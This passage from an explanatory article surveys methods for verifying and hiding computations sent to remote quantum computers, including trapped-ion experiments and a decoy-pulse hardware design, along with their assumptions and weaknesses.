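Improving security adds far fewer rounds than tolerating noise does. At a failure rate of 5 per cent, making ε ten times smaller adds about 4,700 rounds. Van Dam and colleagues consider the 12.5 per cent limit out of reach of current hardware, so they simulated the simplest case, a two-qubit computation with the 25 per cent limit and a customer 10 kilometres from the machine. In the simulation, the computation took between about six minutes and a day, depending on the equipment that sets the angle at which the customer measures each photon.

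Photonic experiments demonstrated the basic ideas first. *Verifiable blind quantum computing with trapped ions and single photons* (Drmota, Nadlinger and colleagues, 2023) describes a later experiment that linked a trapped-ion machine in Oxford to a separate measuring device by optical fibre. The customer measured photons entangled with an ion, rather than sending qubits, and this set the ion's state without revealing it to the provider. The researchers expected about 18 per cent of tests to fail for a two-qubit computation, which is within the limit for verification, but a three-qubit computation was too noisy to verify. They estimated that reducing the chance of accepting a wrong answer to one in 100,000 would take 24,000 rounds, including 14,400 tests. The device leaked about 0.03 bits of information per step, mainly through small timing differences in its electronics.

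Larger demonstrations have not used the separate device. Gustiani, Leichtle and colleagues (2024), in *On-Chip Verified Quantum Computation with an Ion-Trap Quantum Processing Unit*, ran both test and computation rounds entirely on Quantinuum's 20-qubit H1-1 machine. By measuring and reusing qubits, they verified a computation on a 52-qubit grid, the largest of its kind at the time. On average, fewer than 25 per cent of the test rounds failed.

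Their method depends on two assumptions that the version with a separate device does not need. The machine's classical controls must follow instructions honestly, and the noise in preparing a qubit must not depend on its secret angle. The first assumption rules out a compromised controller, which is the main concern in a supply-chain attack, so the experiment rigorously tests for noise but not for sabotage. The second was only approximately true. Gustiani and colleagues calculate that the deviation could weaken the guarantee by up to 0.011 for each qubit prepared. For 52 qubits this comes to 0.57 per round, so two rounds would leave no guarantee, although they say the bound may be too pessimistic.

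Other methods use cryptography to let a customer with only an ordinary computer verify a quantum computer's results. They avoid the quantum link but need many more qubits. *Verifiable blind observable estimation* (2025) combines test and computation rounds to verify programs that estimate an average, for which a majority vote would make no sense.

### Decoy pulses protect secrecy

*Hardware Architecture for a Quantum Computer Trusted Execution Environment* (Trochatos, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to hide a program from the provider without a quantum link. The customer mixes decoy pulses with the real ones and sends an encrypted list of the decoys. A small security chip inside the refrigerator decrypts the list and uses switches to block the decoys before they reach the qubits. The provider can record every pulse but cannot tell which ones are real.

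The design protects the secrecy of a program, not the correctness of its result. It assumes that the provider watches but does not tamper, and that the added chip and switches contain no trojans. A compromised controller could corrupt the result without knowing which pulses were real, by making all of them slightly too strong. The protection itself also distorts the results. In tests that imitated the switches on IBM machines, the output distributions differed from those of unprotected circuits by 0.16 to 0.26, more than the tolerance of 0.10 in Sipani's simpler check.
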